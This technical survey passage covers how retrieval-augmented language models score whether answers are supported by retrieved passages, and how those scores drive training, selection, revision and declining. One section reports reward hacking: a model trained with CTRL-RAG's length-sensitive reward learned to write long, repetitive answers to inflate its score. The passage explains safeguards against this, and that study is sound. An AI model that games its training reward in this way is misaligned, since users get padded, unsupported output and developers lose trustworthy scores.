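A trained critic may not work well on unfamiliar text. In *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) tried Self-RAG's critic on biomedical material and found that its support labels matched GPT-4's only 69.9% of the time. They had GPT-4 label 5,000 biomedical samples and trained the critic further on them, which raised agreement to 75.9%. They then used the new critic to annotate about 84,000 examples for a medical generator, Self-BioRAG.

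Most of Self-BioRAG's gain came from changes other than its reflection tokens. Jeong and colleagues removed its components one after another and measured average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Accuracy fell from 46.5% to 45.2% without the reflection tokens, and to 39.2% once they had also removed the medical documents, search model and training examples. However, the support ratings had little chance to affect accuracy in this test, because the model retrieved passages for only 8% to 12% of the questions.

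*OPEN-RAG* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) adapts Self-RAG to questions that need more than one passage. It keeps Self-RAG's critic and token types but has the model rate a set of passages together. It adds 28,000 training examples built from two-step questions, many with passages that look relevant but don't help (distractors). It also splits parts of the network into eight "experts", small add-on modules, with two active at a time. The data mattered more than the experts. On HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, the version without experts beat Self-RAG by 21.7 percentage points, and the experts added another 1.4.

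For these two-step questions, a rule replaces the critic's support label. The label is "fully supported" if every passage in the set counts as relevant, and "partially supported" if only some do. Two passages can therefore support an answer jointly, which Self-RAG's one-passage rating doesn't allow. The rule doesn't compare the answer's wording with the passages, but it works on the training data because the answers there are reference answers. As a result, the added examples cannot teach the model to spot a wrong answer written from the right passages.

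### Scoring sentences to make the next training data

GenDiE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, built on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, has no support labels. Its score is the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens when the passages are in the prompt:

score(a) = (1/T) × Σ log p(aₜ | question, passages, earlier text)

Here T is the number of tokens in sentence a. A score of −0.22 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.80. A high score means that the model would readily write the sentence in this context, which can happen because the passages contain it or because the sentence is familiar to the model.

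The first round of training aims to reduce the effect of familiarity on the model's scores. It pairs each sentence of a reference answer with one the model wrote without any passages, and trains the model to give the reference sentence the higher score. In later rounds, the model writes both sentences in each pair. It samples three versions of each next sentence, producing a tree of possible answers. Software picks the branch that best matches the reference answer, then pairs each sentence on it with a rejected alternative, but only if the chosen sentence already has the higher score.

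That last condition filters out some bad pairs, but it also limits training to pairs where the model's score favours the reference branch. When the score wrongly favours the alternative, the condition removes the pair, so training does not correct the mistake.

### Reinforcement learning in 2026

Self-RAG trains its generator to imitate fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces several outputs, software gives each one a reward, and training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. Systems from 2026 use this method to train judgements closely related to support, but they reward different things.

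*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correctly judging whether the passages suffice to answer the question. The correct verdict is known because half the training examples include the supporting passages and the other half have distractors instead. The model must either quote the key evidence or warn that the evidence is insufficient. A valid format adds 0.5 to the reward, and a correct verdict adds 1. When the evidence is sufficient, the reward is higher if the model's quotation and answer match the references.

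On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, the small Qwen3-4B model flagged 74.9% of the cases with insufficient evidence after training, up from 42.2% with a prompt alone. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%, so part of the gain came from more caution. Judging whether the evidence is sufficient also differs from rating support, because an answer can misstate passages that contain enough evidence.

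*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an image question-answering agent to mark each search result as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 is given the correct answer and supplies the marks that the agent should reproduce. After training, the agent works without GPT-5.

*EvidenceRL* (2026) trains a model to write text that its sources support. An entailment model compares the written reasoning with each source to produce a grounding score, which has twice the weight of correctness or format in the reward. The entailment model, not the model being trained, judges whether the text is supported.

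### Learning to write what the scorer accepts

Training on a score rewards whatever raises it, including output that the scorer overrates. If a scorer accepts vague claims, the model can learn to be vague. If the model is its own scorer, training can also make the scorer more lenient. Self-RAG largely avoids this during training because a separate critic provides its labels, which stay fixed. GenDiE is more at risk because each round's scores help choose the next round's data.

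The clearest failure comes from a system that rewards reliance. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, compute how much less probable the model's answer becomes when they remove the most important supporting document:

E = log p(answer | all documents) − log p(answer | documents without the key one)

E is a sum over tokens, so longer answers can score higher. When Tan and colleagues used it without correcting for length, the model quickly learned to write long, repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length. Dividing by the number of tokens, T, stopped the growth but also hindered learning. Dividing by √T worked best. Answers grew longer at first, then their length stabilized. This correction reduces the incentive to write long answers but doesn't remove it. If every token contributed equally, an answer four times as long would still receive twice the reward, though in practice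 repeated material contributes less per token.

A reward can also fail by ignoring missing evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested ARENA, a reinforcement learning method with such a reward. Qwen3-4B trained with ARENA learned to answer even when the evidence was insufficient, and flagged insufficient evidence in only 20.7% of the QASPER cases, about half the rate of the prompted model.

GenDiE provides some evidence that self-scoring can work. Li and colleagues ran its second round twice from the same candidate sentences, once with the model's own score and once with an outside entailment model called T5. They then measured support with T5 and with AlignScore, a scorer that neither version had trained on. These are the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need paragraph-length answers:

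| Model | Support, AlignScore | Support, T5 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 70.18 | 63.02 | 43.11 |
| After training on its own scores | 73.05 | 68.17 | 43.55 |
| After training on T5's scores | 73.80 | 70.31 | 42.30 |

Self-scoring improved support on both outside measures. Training on T5's scores improved it more, and the AlignScore results confirm that the model was not merely exploiting T5. But training on T5's scores also made answers slightly less correct. The differences are small, and on a second test set both methods improved correctness.

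When GenDiE scored whole answers instead of single sentences, the passages supported its ASQA answers less well from one training round to the next. This version gave the right date when asked when Apple made the first iPhone, but then called the phone a "game-changer", a claim found in none of the passages. A single score for a paragraph can hide an unsupported sentence, so the training pairs chosen with it are less reliable.

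Rating single sentences is one safeguard. Another is to tie the reward to something the model can't influence, usually a reference answer. Tan and colleagues multiply their reward by correctness, so a wrong answer gets no reward however closely it follows a document. The image agent gets credit for its ratings only when its final answer is correct. Without that condition, it could be rewarded for good ratings while failing the task. Zhao and colleagues use equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient cases, so a model that always gives the same verdict is right only half the time.

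Checking answers for correctness only partly keeps support scores accurate, because a model that recalls "1954" from its training passes the check even if no passage contains the date. To tell whether support scores have drifted, developers need a scorer that wasn't used in training, and preferably some human ratings.

### When a trained rater is worth the cost

For most developers, prompting a strong general model is now the better choice. Self-RAG trained its critic to imitate GPT-4 at lower cost, but developers can now prompt much stronger models directly. A prompted scorer needs no training data, and switching to a better one takes little work. If developers instead train the answering model to rate its own sentences, they have to repeat that training whenever they replace the model, and perhaps for each new subject, as the medical results suggest.

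In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training a 4B model added only 1.9 points on QASPER and 3.4 on HotpotQA. The trained model beat a prompted DeepSeek-chat, a much larger general model, by 4.6 and 9.4 points, but the untrained 4B model, given a suitable prompt, also beat DeepSeek-chat on both. A larger trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, beat DeepSeek-chat by only 1.0 point on QASPER and trailed it by 1.0 on HotpotQA. The researchers ran each experiment once and trained no model larger than 8B.

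Training makes sense in narrower cases: when a service handles so many questions that extra calls dominate its costs, when users can't wait for a second pass, or when confidential text must stay on hardware too small for a strong general model. It also helps when the system must choose between sentences as it writes. The developer needs good labels from the intended subject. Zhao and colleagues used about 2,000 to 2,600 annotated questions per dataset, each with its key evidence marked.

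A developer can also stop after Self-RAG's first stage and use the small critic as a separate scorer. This brings back the extra model calls, but they take little compute, and the developer can keep the same critic when changing the writing model. Before training either kind of model, it helps to rate a few hundred drafts by hand and check how often a prompted model already agrees with those ratings.

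## Choosing passages and answers by their scores

A support score affects the answer only through the rule that uses it. The rule may pick one sentence or draft from several candidates, or it may keep the best evidence and have the model write the answer again. Most rules combine support with other qualities, so they don't always select the best-supported candidate.

### How Self-RAG scores a sentence

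When Asai and colleagues' model retrieves, it writes one candidate for the next sentence from each passage. Software then gives each candidate a total:

total = text probability + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The numbers are the default weights, which a developer can change without retraining the model. The four terms work as follows:

- **Text probability:** how likely the model was to write the sentence, given the question, the passage and the earlier text.
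- **Relevance:** the probability of the label "relevant", divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant".
- **Support:** the version of the support score that gives half credit for "partially supported".
- **Usefulness:** an average over the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The ratings from 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Usefulness has half the weight of support but twice the range, so moving from the worst usefulness rating to the best adds a full point to the total, as much as moving from no support to full support. Since the usefulness rating ignores factual accuracy, a sentence that reads like a helpful reply can make up for a lot of missing evidence.

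As with GenDiE's score, the text probability can be high just because the fact is familiar from training. It also depends on length if the software multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. For example, if each token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token sentence gets 0.36 and a 40-token sentence gets 0.13. Averaging over the tokens removes the penalty on longer sentences. In the code that Asai and colleagues released, the text probability is optional, though their example commands switch it on.

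The system uses beam search, which extends several partial answers at once instead of committing to the best sentence straight away. By default it keeps two. With five passages, the model writes five candidates for the first sentence and the software keeps the best two. The model then writes up to five continuations of each, giving up to ten candidates for the second sentence, and the software again keeps two. At the default limit of six steps, the model may write up to 55 candidate sentences to produce one answer.

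### Two candidates compared

Suppose that two passages lead to two different sentences, A and B, with these scores:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| p(fully), p(partially), p(none) | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Support | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 | 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80 |
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| **Total with default weights** | **2.20** | **2.05** |
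| Total with a support weight of 1.5 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Total with a support weight of 2 | 2.70 | 2.85 |

A wins with the default weights, although its most likely label is "partially supported" and B's is "fully supported". B leads by 0.30 on support. A leads by 0.15 on text probability, 0.10 on relevance and, after weighting, 0.20 on usefulness, for a total of 0.45. The two sentences therefore tie when the support weight is 1.5 (0.45 / 0.30), and B wins at any higher weight.

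On questions that need paragraph-length answers, Asai and colleagues found that raising the support weight made citations more precise but the text less fluent. Longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations don't fully support.

Small choices in the software can affect the result as much as the weights do. Without the half credit for partial support, A's support score would fall to 0.2 and B's to 0.7, and B would win 1.95 to 1.90. LlamaIndex, a library for building RAG systems, includes a version of Asai and colleagues' method that leaves out the text probability. A and B would then tie at 1.80, and the code would keep whichever passage came first in the search results.

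If A and B were the only candidates, a beam of two would keep both at this step. B could still end up in the answer if its continuations scored better than A's.

### Weighing support or requiring it

In a weighted sum, high scores elsewhere can outweigh a lack of support. A third candidate, C, has a text probability of 0.90, a relevance of 0.95 and a usefulness of 1.0. The model gives "no support" a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two labels 0.1, so C's support score is 0.15. Its total is 2.50, higher than A's or B's. An answer could get such scores by stating a well-known fact that is on topic but not in the passage.

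Asai and colleagues also describe a hard rule that drops any candidate the model labels "no support". This would remove C whatever its other scores. The system would still need the totals to rank A and B, since neither has "no support" as its most likely label.

The hard rule uses only the most probable label, so it discards a candidate with probabilities of 0.41 for "no support" and 0.40 for "fully supported", but keeps it if the two numbers are reversed. The rule can also eliminate every candidate, in which case the developer has to decide what happens next. The weighted sum always gives some candidate the highest total, even if all of them are bad. For a service that must avoid unsupported claims, it makes sense to apply the hard rule first and rank the remaining candidates.

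For true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, Asai and colleagues add up the scores of all candidates that give the same answer. If three passages each lead to "false" with a score of 1.5, their sum of 4.5 beats a single passage that leads to "true" with 2.4. Adding the scores is reasonable if the passages are independent, but if all three copy the same press release, the system counts one piece of evidence three times.

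### Choosing between whole drafts

Speculative RAG, the system from Wang and colleagues in which a large model judges a small model's drafts, selects a complete answer instead of building one sentence by sentence. For most of their tests, it worked like this:

1. The search returns ten documents. An embedding model represents each one as a list of numbers that reflects its content in relation to the question, and a clustering algorithm sorts the documents into two groups.
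2. Software picks one document at random from each group, and repeats this until it has five different pairs.
3. A small model, the drafter, writes an answer and a rationale from each pair. The five drafts run in parallel.
4. A larger general model, the verifier, scores each answer together with its rationale, and the system returns the draft with the highest final score.

The grouping makes a draft less likely to rely on two near-copies of the same text. Wang and colleagues trained the drafter on about 40,000 examples, with rationales written by Google's Gemini Ultra, but did not train the verifier further.

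The final score is a product:

final score = drafting × self-consistency × self-reflection

The drafting score is the drafter's probability of writing the rationale from the documents plus its probability of then writing the answer. The self-consistency score is the verifier's probability of producing the answer and rationale given only the question. The self-reflection score is the verifier's probability of answering "Yes" when asked about support.

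The system multiplies these scores, so high scores can't easily make up for a very low one. A draft with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 gets 0.041 and ranks below a draft with 0.4 on all three, which gets 0.064. If the system added the scores, the first draft would rank higher, with 1.85 against 1.20.

### What the verifier misses

The verifier judges each draft without seeing the documents, so it can't check the rationale against them. Wang and colleagues give two examples of errors it can miss.

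In the first example, the question is who starred as Doralee Rhodes in the 1980 film *Nine to Five*. One pair of documents covers the later stage musical, and the draft based on it names Diana DeGarmo, who played Doralee on a national tour. The other pair includes a page on Dolly Parton, who is the correct answer.

| Draft | Drafting | Self-consistency | Self-reflection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
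| Diana DeGarmo | 0.659 | 0.342 | 0.524 | 0.118 |
| Dolly Parton | 0.710 | 0.435 | 0.745 | 0.230 |

The right draft wins, but its rationale makes claims that the printed extracts don't support. It says that Parton played Doralee in the film and later "reprised" the role in the musical. The extracts call *9 to 5* Parton's film, but they mention Doralee only as a character in the musical, and they credit Parton with the musical's score, not with a part in it. The drafter probably filled in the film role from its training, and it seems to have made up the stage role. The verifier has no text that would reveal either addition. "Yes" is the right reply to the prompt's question because the rationale states that Parton played the part.

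The second case has the opposite fault. The task is to judge a claim that environmentalists' bad policies caused many of the problems with forest fires, and the reference answer is "false". The winning draft answers "false" on the grounds that changes in land use caused Indonesia's forest fires in 1997. One of the documents supports that rationale, but the causes of one country's fires in one year don't show whether a general claim about policy is true. The verifier still gave "Yes" a probability of 0.95. The competing draft, which answered "true", got 0.89. The final scores were 0.105 for the winning draft and 0.099 for the other.

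The other two scores offer limited protection. The self-consistency score is higher for answers that seem likely without any documents, so it favours what the verifier learned in training. Only the drafting score depends on the documents, and it comes from the model that wrote the rationale. Removing the drafting score also reduced accuracy the least in Wang and colleagues' trivia test, by 0.19 percentage points.

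A developer can close part of this gap by checking each sentence of the rationale against the documents before the verifier scores the draft. This check would slow the system, and speed is one of its main attractions.

### Keeping supported statements and rewriting the answer

Choosing a single draft discards whatever was good in the others. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a three-stage process to collect every statement that passes a support check and have the model rewrite the answer from those statements.

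The model drafts an answer from the top five passages and cites them in each sentence. Software splits the draft into statements. For each statement, it joins the cited passages and runs an entailment model to test whether they establish the statement. It deletes the statements that fail.

The second stage searches for evidence that the draft missed. Taking one passage at a time, the model outputs "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the passage helps answer the question. If the output is "Yes", the model writes an answer from that passage alone. The entailment model checks the resulting statements against the passage, and the software attaches the citation to those that pass.

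Finally, the model receives the surviving statements with their citations, along with the original passages. It is prompted to put the statements in a sensible order, remove repetition and merge citations without changing the meaning. It doesn't have to match sources to claims, because the statements already have citations.

The *Brown* draft shows how the first two stages complement each other. Suppose the draft says that the Court decided the case in 1954, citing the database record, and that all nine justices agreed, citing the page that calls the decision unanimous. A strict entailment model would accept the first statement and reject the second, because the page doesn't give the number of justices. In the second stage, the language model might write "The decision was unanimous" from the same page, and that statement would pass. The final answer would then give the year and say that the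 decision was unanimous, with a suitable citation for each.

In one test, Qian and colleagues found that removing either of the two stages that supply statements left answers with fewer of the expected facts. Removing the entailment checks hardly affected correctness but made the citations much worse.

Qian and colleagues describe no check after the rewrite, so the last stage can reintroduce errors. The model could turn "unanimous" back into "nine votes to none", since it has that fact from training. It could also merge two statements so that a source appears to support both, or drop a qualification for brevity. The instruction not to change the meaning reduces these risks but can't rule them out. The simplest safeguard is to run the same entailment check on the final sentences, since the system already has the model for it and the answer is usually short.

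A related method goes further and withholds the passages from the model that writes the answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, train a model to extract evidence, and a second model answers from the extract alone. For each training question, the extractor produces ten versions, and after removing near-duplicates the researchers score each one on three qualities. Faithfulness measures how far the passage entails the extract. Conciseness measures how similar the extract is to a one-sentence version of the correct answer. Helpfulness depends on how much the extract raises a model's probability of giving the correct answer:

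helpfulness = p(answer with extract) / [p(answer with extract) + p(answer without it)]

This is a simplified form of the paper's formula. If the extract raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its helpfulness is 0.75. If the model already knows the answer and the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, the helpfulness is about 0.51, even if the extract states the answer perfectly. The score therefore measures how much the model relies on the extract more than how well the extract supports the answer, so a separate faithfulness score is necessary. All this scoring happens during training. Nothing checks the new extract when the system answers a real question, so the answering model would receive any error in it without the original text to correct it.

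### Re-rating passages with a provisional answer

A draft can also help to decide which passages are useful. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, alternate between answering and selecting. If q is the question and D is the full list of retrieved passages, round t consists of two steps:

1. answer(t) = model(q, selection(t − 1))
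2. selection(t) = model(q, D, answer(t))

The model first writes an answer from all the passages. It then selects the passages useful for producing that answer, writes a new answer from the selection, and selects again. It chooses from the full list every time, so a passage dropped in one round can return in the next. The process stops after three rounds, or sooner if the selection stops changing.

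The provisional answer can be explicit, meaning a short reply to the question, or implicit, meaning a list of the information needed to answer it. A longer version of the method also has the model re-rank the passages by relevance in every round. Adding this re-ranking usually improved results on questions that need long answers and on passage lists that included misleading text, but often made them worse on simpler factual questions.

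Most of the benefit came from answering before selecting. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages per question, some of them deliberately false. They measured the selection with F1, which combines the share of selected passages that are useful with the share of useful passages selected. An old version of ChatGPT scored 59.4 when it selected passages directly, 72.4 when it wrote an answer first and then selected passages in a separate step, and 73.6 when it could repeat those two steps for up to three rounds. It scored 66.1 when it wrote the answer and selected passages in the same output.

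The model usually selected passages better when given the whole list than when given one passage at a time, presumably because it could compare them. The newer Qwen3-8B was an exception in some settings. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scored 56.0 after a single selection step, the same as the longer version of the method scored after three rounds without reasoning, but it took 31 seconds per question instead of 7. A strong reasoning model may therefore depend less on repeated rounds.

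The method rates how useful a passage is for the provisional answer, which isn't quite the same as how well the passage supports it. A passage that contradicts the answer may be the most important one on the list, but the model is prompted for passages that help to generate "the reference answer", which is only its own first attempt. If that attempt is wrong, the selection can reinforce the mistake.

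A selection of passages can stop changing even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the question is when the Supreme Court told schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". The phrase comes from the second *Brown* ruling, in 1955. A model that answers "1954" might select the record of the first ruling and leave out the page on the second. The next answer would again be "1954", so the selection would stay the same and the process would stop. One precaution is to ask separately for passages that conflict with the provisional answer and keep them in the selection.

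### When the support is spread over two passages

The methods above can fail if an answer needs facts from different passages. Suppose the user asks in what year the author of the *Brown* opinion was born. The first step is to identify the author, and the second is to find the birth year. The search returns three passages:

- **Case page:** Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote the opinion in *Brown*.
- **Biography:** Earl Warren was born in 1891. The extract doesn't mention *Brown*.
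- **Court history:** Fred Vinson, born in 1890, was chief justice when the Court first heard *Brown*.

Self-RAG would write one sentence from each passage. With invented but plausible scores and the default weights, the result might be:

| Passage | Candidate sentence | Text probability | Relevance | Support | Usefulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case page | Earl Warren, who wrote the opinion, was born in 1891. | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
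| Biography | Earl Warren, who wrote the opinion, was born in 1891. | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| Court history | The chief justice when the Court first heard the case was born in 1890. | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.45 |

The sentence about Vinson answers a different question, but it scores highest because one passage fully supports it. The correct sentence gets only half the full support score from each of the other passages. Raising the support weight makes this error worse. At a weight of 2, the wrong sentence scores 3.40 and the correct one scores 2.70.

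Combining the separate scores doesn't solve the problem, because they don't show which half of the sentence each passage supports. The higher of the two support scores for the correct sentence is 0.50, and so is the average. Their sum is 1.0, which looks like full support, but two passages that both name Warren and omit the birth year would also add up to 1.0.

The biography also seems irrelevant until the system has identified Warren. VeriCite's first stage could handle the question, since it joins the cited passages before checking a statement, but its second stage evaluates each passage alone and might reject the biography as unhelpful. Qian and colleagues suspect that this stage is poorly suited to questions that require combining passages. Zhang and colleagues' method has an advantage here because the model has a reason to select the biography once the provisional answer names Warren.

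Speculative RAG's grouping works better for two-step questions that compare two things than for those that link one fact to another. Wang and colleagues give the example of which novelist was born first, Morgan Llywelyn or Robert Jordan. The documents fell into four groups, two about each writer, so every draft got information on both. Grouping can't identify a missing link such as Warren's name. The system answered 78% of comparison questions correctly, but only 42% of linked questions.

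### Checking single claims

One solution is to split the sentence into claims and check each separately. The case page fully supports "Earl Warren wrote the *Brown* opinion", and the biography fully supports "Earl Warren was born in 1891". The system can then accept both claims and cite the right passage for each. The sentence about Vinson would also pass, so the system still needs to check whether the answer fits the question.

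Splitting can lose the connection between the claims. If the biography were about another man called Earl Warren, both claims would still pass, but the combined sentence could be false. A more careful split would keep identifying details in the second claim, as in "The Earl Warren who was chief justice was born in 1891". The biography would support this version only if it mentioned his office.

The scorer can also rate the whole sentence against all the passages at once. To find out which passages the sentence needs, software can remove them one at a time and repeat the rating, which takes six calls for five passages. If the score drops without the biography, the answer should cite it. If the score doesn't drop when a passage is removed, the software should leave that passage out of the remaining tests. Otherwise, if two passages contain the same birth year, removing either one alone won't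 lower the score, and both will seem unnecessary.

### Scoring sets of passages

Several recent systems choose a set of passages before the model writes anything. *OptiSet* (2026) uses one prompt to have a model find passages for each requirement of the question and another to have it remove irrelevant or repetitive ones. *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) trains a model to pick the smallest sufficient set, so the number of passages can vary with the question.

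Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, train a model to give one score to a whole set. The training data consists of questions with known evidence. From each correct set, the researchers create worse ones by adding an irrelevant passage, removing a necessary one or swapping one for the other. The model learns to rank complete sets above incomplete ones, and to prefer fewer irrelevant passages when two sets are equally complete. For the question about the *Brown* opinion, the desired order would be:

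1. Case page and biography
2. Case page, biography and Court history
3. Case page alone
4. Case page and Court history
5. Court history alone

The second set ranks above the third because a model can often ignore an extra passage but can't answer from the documents if a necessary one is missing. The biography has little value by itself but is essential alongside the case page, and scoring each passage's relevance separately can't capture that dependence.

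The search is difficult because k passages form 2^k − 1 possible sets, which is 31 for five passages but more than a billion for 30. Song and Lee therefore search in two stages. A fast scorer starts with single passages, keeps the best sets and tries adding one more passage to each. It reuses earlier calculations and ignores the order of the passages. A slower model then processes the full text of the most promising sets and chooses the best one.

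Scoring sets of passages helped most when the question had few direct links to the necessary passages, as with the biography. It works best alongside ordinary relevance scores. In all six settings that Song and Lee tested, combining the passages chosen by each method gave more correct answers than taking the ten most relevant passages, and used about seven passages on average.

A set's score depends only on the question and the passages, so the system still has to check the draft. If the model has the right two passages but writes that Warren was born in 1819, the score stays the same.

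## Revising, searching again or declining when support is low

When a draft gets a low support score, the system can revise it, search again or decline to answer. The right choice depends on why the score is low. Take the draft "The Court decided *Brown* in 1954, by nine votes to none":

| What the passages contain | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The year and the word "unanimous" | Revise | "The Court decided *Brown* unanimously in 1954." |
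| The year but nothing about the vote | Search again | A new query about the vote |
| Still nothing about the vote after more searches | Decline that part | "The Court decided *Brown* in 1954. The sources found do not give the vote." |

A single score can't distinguish these cases, so the system needs either more information about the evidence or a fixed policy. Of three systems from 2026, PAVE always revises, Self-MedRAG always searches again, and BeliefRAG chooses between several actions.

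### Revising the draft

PAVE, from Huang and colleagues, suits cases where the passages contain the evidence but the draft doesn't match it. The model extracts short facts from the passages, drafts an answer and a rationale from them, and then scores the draft against the same facts. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system returns the draft unchanged. Otherwise, the model writes a new answer using the question, facts, draft, rationale and score.

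This takes three model calls, plus a fourth if the draft needs revision. The system also records the facts, draft, score and final answer, so a reviewer can find the step where an error began.

PAVE's revision step gives the model the score but no list of the claims that failed, so the model has to find the problem again. PAVE doesn't score the revised answer. It also doesn't search again, so if the extraction step missed the word "unanimous", the most the model can safely do is delete the mention of the vote. A developer could have the scorer list the unsupported claims and score the revised answer too, then have the system search again or decline if that answer still fails.

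Sometimes only the citations need revising. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. An answer with that date is valid, but the reader can't verify it unless it cites both documents. A scorer that compares the answer only with the cited documents may give it a low score, and rewriting the text could then spoil a good answer. The system should therefore check a low-scoring draft against all the retrieved passages before changing the wording.

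### Searching for the missing fact

Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-MedRAG*, use the unsupported parts of a draft to write the next query. Their system answers medical questions as follows:

1. A keyword search and an embedding search each rank the passages, and software merges the two rankings.
2. The model writes an answer and a rationale.
3. An entailment model compares each statement in the rationale with every passage. A statement counts as supported if its highest entailment confidence exceeds 0.5.
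4. The support score is the share of statements that pass. If it is at least 0.7, the system returns the answer.
5. Otherwise, the software adds the unsupported statements to the query and starts again. The model also receives the earlier queries, passages and drafts.

This can supply a missing link between passages. Suppose the question is again when the author of the *Brown* opinion was born, and the first search finds only the case page. The rationale has two statements, that Earl Warren wrote the opinion and that Warren was born in 1891. The case page supports only the first, so the score is 0.5. The next query includes Warren's name, which the original question lacked, so it is much more likely to find the biography.

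Even a wrong guess can help the search. If the model had written 1819, the query would still contain "Warren" and "born", and the model could correct the year from the biography. But if the model had named the wrong author, it would have searched for the wrong person.

The thresholds are lenient for medical advice. A rationale with ten statements passes even if three have no support. The system can also be too strict, because it uses only the best single passage for each statement and may reject a statement that needs two. The check covers only the passages from the current round, so a statement that an earlier passage supported can fail if the new search doesn't return that passage.

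The published procedure repeats until a draft passes, with no limit on rounds and no option to decline. In Ryan and colleagues' tests, most of the improvement came in the second round. A third round made little difference on one set of questions and slightly reduced accuracy on the other, so a limit of two or three rounds seems sensible.

A system can also check for missing facts before drafting an answer. In *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026), a model processes medical articles in small batches, for example five at a time. After each batch, the model judges whether the evidence covers the main parts of the question, and the search stops once it does. This avoids drafting from incomplete evidence, but the final answer still needs a support check.

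### Choosing between the responses

BeliefRAG, from Pu, makes a new decision after each step. It starts with the scorer's ratings for support, conflict, gap and uncertainty. Software adds three measures: how relevant the search results are, how much new information the last search brought, and how much of the token budget is gone. It combines these into running estimates, which blend the latest values with earlier ones so that one odd rating has less effect. It then applies these rules in order:

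| Condition, with default values | Action |
|---|---|
| Conflict is at least 0.50, or reliability is below 0.30 | Correct the evidence |
| The estimated chance of a correct answer is at least 0.50, and conflict is acceptable | Answer |
| The estimated chance that another search would make the question answerable is at least 0.10, and budget remains | Search again, rewriting the query first if the last search added little |
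| None of these applies | Stop and give the best available answer, or decline |

Correction comes first because one passage can support a draft well while another contradicts it. The software computes "reliability" from relevance, support and conflict, not from the source's reputation, so a false but relevant page can get a high value.

To correct the evidence, the system removes the passages that the scorer flagged as unhelpful, rewrites the query and searches for replacements. Removing a weak passage doesn't supply the missing fact, and it may take away a useful clue. On questions that link several facts, Pu measured 68% accuracy for the full system, and 63% both for a version that removed passages without replacing them and for one with no correction. The question sets were small, but the result fits the argument that removing passages isn't enough on its own.

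Correction may also be the only way to get a second search. If the developer hasn't fitted the third rule to data, the software uses fixed estimates of the chance that another search will help. These are 0.59 before the first search, 0.073 after it and 0.050 from then on. Only 0.59 exceeds the minimum of 0.10, so the rule doesn't trigger a second search.

The earlier example about the drummer on the Private Music label shows how the rules work together. After the first search, the estimated chance of a correct answer was 0.49, just below the threshold. The system kept only the passage that named Ringo Starr, then searched for his group. Although that search found nothing relevant, the estimate rose to 0.53, and the system answered "The Beatles".

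The answer was correct, but its support rating was only 0.30. The second rule allows this because it estimates whether an answer is correct, even if the model answered from memory. The answer prompt tells the model to give its best guess if the documents don't contain the answer. With the weights that Pu reports, the estimate is about 0.41 when support is zero and every other measure is at its worst, and about 0.79 when all are at their best. A poorly supported answer can therefore reach 0.50 without high scores on the other measures. If a developer raised the threshold to 0.80, the second rule would never allow an answer. To prevent unsupported answers, a developer should add a separate minimum for support.

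### When the passages cannot answer the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved passages as sufficient if some plausible, definite answer to the question follows from them. A system can judge sufficiency without a draft, whereas support concerns one particular answer.

In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, an article about the same research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "404" web page error its name. A passage that explains what causes the error is relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory, is sufficient whether or not the story is true. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient if there is no way to resolve the conflict.

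Models often answer when they should decline. Joren and colleagues found that models from 2024 declined less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. When the passages were insufficient to answer the question, the models gave many wrong answers. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, answered 66.1% of such questions incorrectly, compared with 10.2% of questions when it had no passages.

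The simplest remedy is to decline whenever the context is insufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues advise against this because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some answers came from training, and some were lucky guesses at yes/no questions. In other cases, the passages provided one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training.

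Their alternative combines two signals. One is a yes/no sufficiency label from a separate model. The other is the answering model's confidence, which they measure either by asking for a probability or by sampling 20 answers and having the model judge each one five times. A logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability, then predicts whether the answer is wrong. With invented weights, it might be:

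risk of error = σ(2 − 1 × sufficient − 3 × confidence)

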